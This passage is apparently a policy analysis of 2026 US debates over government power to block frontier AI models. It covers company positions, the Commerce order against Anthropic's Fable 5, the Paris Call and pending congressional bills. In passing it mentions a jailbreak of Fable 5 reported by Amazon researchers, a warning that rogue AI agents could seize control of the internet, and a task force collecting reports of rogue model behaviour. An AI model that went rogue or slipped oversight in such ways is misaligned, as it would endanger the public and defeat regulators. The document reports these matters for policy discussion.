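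Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic can give the same answer as Microsoft, that its rules would exempt small companies. A developer with $100 million in AI revenue and a $600 million research budget would be exempt however much computing it used. This helps newcomers, but the rules would not cover a dangerous model from a company of that size.

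### Amodei's conditions for a global pause

Amodei's later proposals went further than a review of finished models. In September he called on the whole industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that large numbers of rogue AI agents could seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months.

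Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause in frontier development only if it were global and verifiable and included China. He warned against the United States delaying its own companies alone. Anthropic had set out much the same conditions in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Beijing responded to the December remarks, as The News International reported in *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

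This was less of a plan than headlines suggested. Amodei doubted that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He preferred other ways of slowing development, including national regulation, export controls on chips and limits on distillation. His doubt is reasonable, because the longer a pause lasts, the larger the lead a laboratory can gain by secretly carrying on, and the more reason it has to cheat.

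In June, Anthropic treated a halt to new models as obviously unacceptable. Amodei's call for a slowdown is compatible with that position, because a pause that binds every developer does not send one company's customers to its rivals. But after September, Anthropic could no longer object to a strict standard merely because it would slow the industry. It would have to argue that the standard was arbitrary or applied to only one company, which is closer to Smith's complaint.

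### OpenAI: compulsory tests but no veto

OpenAI had expected to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the release to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told staff in a memo, which Axios quoted from *The Information*, that this was "not our preferred long term model". In public, OpenAI complained that the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It said it agreed because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

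OpenAI's own tests offer some support to both sides. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below the "critical" level in the company's safety rules. On another hacking test, it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text, so officials who worried about a "Mythos-like" model had some basis for the comparison.

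OpenAI objected to that particular process but favours permanent government testing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the day after Trump signed the June executive order, asks for a national law and a stronger CAISI. According to a summary reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safety measures, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments".

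Under this law, officials would probably have known more about Fable 5 before its launch, and Anthropic would have had their recommendations in writing. But if the company had rejected them, officials would have had no more power to stop the release than they had in June. The blueprint also calls for "meaningful accountability mechanisms" when companies break their safety obligations. It is unclear whether releasing a model that CAISI thought too dangerous would count as a breach.

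Other critics doubted that anyone could carry out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that the blueprint's most important requirements, including its evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is arguably a worse problem for Microsoft and Anthropic, because a bad test under Smith's plan could keep a safe model off the market, while under OpenAI's plan it would produce bad advice.

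The two developers also disagree about pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. That law would be modelled partly on Illinois's SB 315, which requires developers to be open about their safety practices. OpenAI argues that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access for testing. Anthropic would accept pre-emption only if the federal law were at least as strict as the strongest measures in the company's own framework, and only for subjects Congress had expressly taken over.

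If Congress passed OpenAI's blueprint unchanged, Anthropic would want the states to keep their powers, because the federal law would include no way to block a dangerous model. This could also matter to Microsoft, because OpenAI is its largest AI partner and opposes the main power that Smith asked for in December. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue.

### Amazon as investor, rival and informant

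Amazon had several interests in what happened to Fable 5. It owns part of Anthropic, builds competing models and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. It might have gained from the shutdown as a rival, but it had a lot to lose as an investor because the order came only days after Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1 trillion.

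These interests conflict, so they do little to explain why Jassy spoke to Bessent. He may simply have thought the finding was dangerous. Amazon would also have looked bad if criminals had used the jailbreak and the public had later learned that its researchers knew about it. The seriousness of the flaw is a better test of the warning than Jassy's motives, and outsiders could judge it more easily if the government published its findings.

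Jassy reportedly warned officials about a risk, and they chose what to do about it. His warning is not evidence that Amazon wanted a recall, or a law that would allow one. Lawmakers could still learn from the episode by requiring companies that report a flaw in someone else's model to declare any stake in the developer or a competitor.

### Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the September accord with Trump. The accord relies on outside auditors and gives the government no power to stop a release. Google and xAI had also agreed to let CAISI test their models.

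Their responses to European rules had been more varied. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, as did Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Amazon, like Microsoft's, supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt, and called for a single federal standard. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose Amodei's proposal for tighter export controls on chips, which would reduce its sales in China.

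### The positions compared

In the table, "unclear" means that a company's public actions are compatible with more than one answer.

| Company | Should government be able to stop a release? | On what legal basis? | Who should test? | Should federal law displace state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | A new act of Congress | A federal agency, in addition to developers and independent evaluators | Not one of the December plan's five parts; its lobbyists backed the 2025 ban on state rules |
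| Anthropic | Yes, or at least deter it | A new statute with listed violations, perhaps enforced through the courts | Developers and independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Only if the federal law is at least as strict as its framework, and only on the same subjects |
| OpenAI | No | A new federal law that makes evaluation compulsory | CAISI | Yes, for laws on the same frontier risks |
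| Amazon | Unclear; Jassy's warning does not settle it | Unclear | Unclear | Its lobbyists backed the 2025 ban |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | Unclear; the September accord includes no such power | Voluntary pledges for now, perhaps law later | Outside auditors; CAISI also tests Google's and xAI's models | Google's and Meta's lobbyists backed the 2025 ban; Huang wanted one federal standard; xAI unclear |

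Microsoft and Anthropic are closest on the first question, though they would give officials different amounts of discretion. Microsoft and OpenAI are closer on the third, because both want the federal government to lead the testing.

### What the companies signed in Paris

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Smith, Altman and Amodei joined by video, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed. Bessent also took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

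The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, and states that others may still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX are on neither list. The text also varies slightly, as the Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) call for urgent results on "verification", a word missing from the Canadian version.

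The declaration echoes Smith's July complaint, describing a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" as a point of consensus. The signatories, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For American companies, this promise has little effect at home until the United States publishes such standards, which all three are still asking Congress to write.

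The developers' other promises leave them a lot of room:

- They will disclose what their models can do, along with known limitations and risks.
- They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements.
- They will build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, and it covers more than a review before release would because it includes models that a company uses only internally. But the developer decides when to shut a model down, so the promise would not have settled the June dispute. The words "within their control" also exclude downloaded open-weight models, which probably made it easier for Mistral and Hugging Face to sign.

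Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. It also sets no deadlines for developers, whereas the companies that signed the September accord later accepted dates for hiring auditors and setting internal standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, while Microsoft signed only the Paris declaration. Google and Meta signed only the September accord, so their absence from Paris is weak evidence that they reject safety commitments in general.

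## What the Trump administration and Congress did

No official appears to have answered Smith by name. Nolan's interview included no reply from the White House or the Commerce Department, so the administration's answer can only be inferred from what officials said and did before and after it. Members of Congress answered in more detail, and by early December they had drafted several bills that would let officials block a dangerous model, but none had passed.

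### The case for acting without detailed rules

PYMNTS reported that Trump's own argument was about America's lead over China, which was also the reason he gave for rejecting an earlier version of the June executive order. He called off the signing on 21 May, hours before AI executives were due at the ceremony. That version would have invited companies to give the government early access to new models, according to The Washington Times (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gives a simpler main reason for the cancellation, that the president "just hates regulation".

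Several news outlets reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had argued against the order. Musk called this false and said he still didn't know what the order contained. Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026). The evidence is stronger for Sacks, who discussed the order with Trump before the planned signing, according to Axios's sources. Kahn (2026) also says in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks played a key role in the lobbying.

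Opponents also feared a licensing regime, although the draft said that nothing in it created a mandatory licence, so they must have been worried about what a voluntary scheme might become. That worry was reasonable, but three weeks later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, and Sacks defended it. His two positions are compatible, because an emergency order against one product is narrower than a permanent review of every new model. But the order gave Anthropic less protection than a licensing law normally would.

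White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the order with Bessent and Cairncross despite Sacks's initial resistance, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The delay probably made little difference to Anthropic. If Trump had signed in May and given agencies the same 60 days, their deadline for finishing the framework would have been 20 July, almost six weeks after Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

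The China argument is a good reason to keep reviews short but a weaker reason to avoid written rules, because the lack of rules didn't prevent delay. Anthropic couldn't sell its best public model in the US or abroad for 18 days, while Chinese developers could keep selling theirs. Not everyone in the administration saw China only as a competitor. According to WIRED, the signing freed Bessent to explore talks with Beijing about a similar framework for advanced AI.

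Officials' best argument was speed. They issued a binding letter about a day after Jassy's warning, while an ordinary regulation with a public comment period takes months. But Congress can give an agency emergency powers in advance and still specify what an order must contain, as one of the bills described below would do.

### What officials announced after July

Trump's tone changed several times in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary safety accord with six AI companies. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed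 careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

None of these three remarks changed a rule. They also conflict less than they seem to, since someone can accept voluntary guardrails and oppose binding ones. In July, Smith's position was fairly close to the one Trump took in November. Smith told Nolan that common sense meant "don't be heavy-handed, but have enough of a touch" to do what was necessary. By December, Smith wanted Congress to pass a law within months, and the two men were much further apart.

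The administration's main practical step was the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's 120-day clock runs into February 2027.

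The Force created expectations but no legal duties. In December, its chairs and the companies agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting internal standards. This added deadlines to what Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called a "nonbinding accord". A company that misses a date breaks only a promise to the president. No federal statute backed the instruction to report incidents either, though a company might still comply for fear of another letter from Lutnick. California law already required companies to report serious incidents within 15 days.

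### The June draft and state laws

On 4 June, eight days before the order against Anthropic, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a bipartisan proposal in circulation. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out its main duties:

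- Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year.
- Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they released it.
- They would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Large developers would hire a licensed outside auditor within a year of the law's passage, and again every six months.

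A developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and federal or state attorneys general could seek injunctions. These penalties would have been of little use to officials on 12 June if Anthropic had filed every report but declined to withdraw Fable 5.

In return for the new federal duties, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. This would mostly have affected California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. States could still have enforced general laws, such as those on fraud, and laws on how people sell or use AI.

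Development and use are hard to separate in practice. For example, a state might require chatbots to refuse to give children instructions for self-harm. The law looks like a rule about use if a company complies by adding a filter to its website. But if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, the company could argue that the state is regulating development and that the law is suspended until the three years end.

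The draft was much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected in 2025, but it drew criticism from both sides. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best federal attempt so far, and the first serious one to do openly and lawfully what the Fable 5 episode had shown was necessary. But it thought Congress should not pass the draft without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

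Those two changes conflict politically. AI companies have a reason to accept federal duties if these replace differing state ones. Without pre-emption, they would have to follow the federal law as well as the state laws. OpenAI, for example, has asked for pre-emption, and Trump's officials wanted it too.

### An emergency power to stop a model

Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two weeks after Smith's interview. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Trahan were among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

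The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. He would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate to allow it. The order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days, and he could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis, what it restricted and what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal court in Washington.

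Lutnick could have acted almost as quickly under this bill as he did in June. But his letter gave no facts and set no end date for the controls or conditions for lifting them, so it would not have met most of these requirements.

He might also have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. The bill defines one as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If the risk is that a model will help someone build a cyber weapon, the help must be "not otherwise publicly available". This wording would have made Anthropic's comparison with weaker models a very strong defence. Smith's December plan leaves open whether such comparisons count.

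The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might still not prevent a repeat of the June directive, because another secretary could send the same letter and argue that diversion to foreign spies is a separate ground that the FRONTIER Act does not cover. A court would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

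The July bill offers less on routine reviews. It would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to keep an outside auditor who assessed them continuously. It would not require government tests before each launch. The auditor would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about that, so developers would not know exactly what would satisfy theirs. Smith's plan would also require cloud companies to check their customers, but the bill's summary includes no such requirement.

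### Stronger bills in the autumn

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill to let the federal government block unsafe models. The group included John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let companies challenge a block in federal court and override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

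The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, represents Washington, Microsoft's home state. In March she said she was "committed" to a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). On 7 October she published six principles for regulating frontier AI. They call for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

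Cantwell also wants federal agencies to lead the testing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she asks for help from the national laboratories and from experts in cyber security, biological defence and nuclear security. Smith likewise wants the government to lead. But continuous testing goes further than an evaluation before release, and it would better fit what happened in June, because Amazon's researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak after the model had gone on sale.

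On 19 November, the day Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation, 26 House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that seven were Republicans. George Whitesides, a California Democrat and one of its three chairs, wants the caucus to refine bills and to bring developers, experts and officials together quickly after a serious incident. The caucus can't pass or block legislation itself, but its Republican members show that the president's opposition had not settled the matter within his party.

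That same day Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and another of the caucus's chairs, and two colleagues published the outline of a much tougher bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). By early December the outline had become a full discussion draft, and two other strong bills had appeared. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026)).

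The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a minimum of human oversight. These powers are close to the technical caps Suleyman suggested and to Smith's proposed limit on unsupervised self-improvement. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release, the licence Smith asked for in 2023. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte had not signed on to it.

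The SAFE AI Act is probably the closest of the three to Microsoft's December plan, because the government would do the testing itself, while the other two rely on independent organisations. But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, at the end of the period Smith asked for, routine testing would begin around December 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, so for about a year and a half officials could stop a release without routine test results to inform the decision.

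### Where the measures stood in December

| Measure | Power over releases | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Mainly fines and injunctions for breaking its duties | Suspends laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act followed it |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Displaces state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced as H.R. 9925; not passed |
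| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's new version | Government can block dangerous models | Keeps stronger laws | Proposed without Obernolte; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Keeps stronger laws | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Keeps stronger laws | Introduced in the Senate; not passed |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Government can block some models; companies can sue | Overrides state AI laws | No agreement announced after the talks stalled in September |
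| Cantwell's principles | Mandatory standards and continuous testing | Not specified in reports | Principles, not a bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export licences for foreign remote access | Not affected | Passed the House in January; the Senate does not appear to have voted |

House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation.

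The Remote Access Security Act is the only measure in the table aimed at the gap in export law that made Lutnick's order so doubtful. If it alone became law, Commerce would have a much stronger legal basis for another order like June's, but no new duty to publish a standard, give reasons or set an end date. Smith could then fairly complain that the rules, though more complete, were no more transparent.

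Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then be in control, which may help the stronger bills, but those bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. His remark of 19 November does not suggest that he would sign a licensing law.

### Critics who wanted binding standards

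On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about the legislation under negotiation. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked Congress for mandatory safety standards set by government rather than by companies, compulsory independent evaluation, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

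Smith agrees with much of this. His December plan also rejects self-regulation, and he wants the government to evaluate the most capable models before release. The coalition goes further and asks for tests before a company uses a model internally, which matters because several of the summer's incidents involved unreleased models.

The coalition and Microsoft differ most over how far to trust AI companies. The coalition thinks they "cannot be trusted with setting the rules", while Microsoft works with industry groups to develop safety tests that an agency might adopt. The coalition also wants to protect the kind of state law that Microsoft's lobbyists tried to block in 2025. The letter does not ask for advance notice, reasons or a right of appeal when officials restrict a model, so Congress could meet all three of its requests with a binding standard and still leave Foundry's customers with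 no warning.

### Critics who wanted limits on officials

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, started from the opposite concern. In a commentary written soon after the June directive, it judged the order by four principles of the rule of law:

- Publicity means that people can know the rules. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, not from the government.
- Prospectivity means that they can adjust their conduct in advance. Hardly anyone had expected Commerce to use export controls this way.
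- Legality means that officials act only where they have clear authority, which was doubtful here.
- Generality means that officials treat like cases alike. If strong hacking ability justified the order, other developers with similar models should have received letters too.

Cato's point about generality is the easiest to dispute. Officials could answer that the cases were different because only Fable 5 had a reported jailbreak. That answer holds only if the jailbreak added something new, which Anthropic denied. Cato's point became stronger two weeks later, when officials treated OpenAI differently.

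Cato's first two principles are nearly the same as the complaint Smith made several weeks later. Both also wanted Congress to replace improvised decisions with a law. Smith supported the decision itself, but Cato called officials' justifications for it questionable and noted Moussouris's view that the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

Smith's December plan would satisfy Cato only if Congress added much more to it. A statutory power to stop any model that officials think "too dangerous" would pass the test of legality. It could still fail the other three tests if the agency kept its criteria secret, changed them without notice or applied them to one company at a time.
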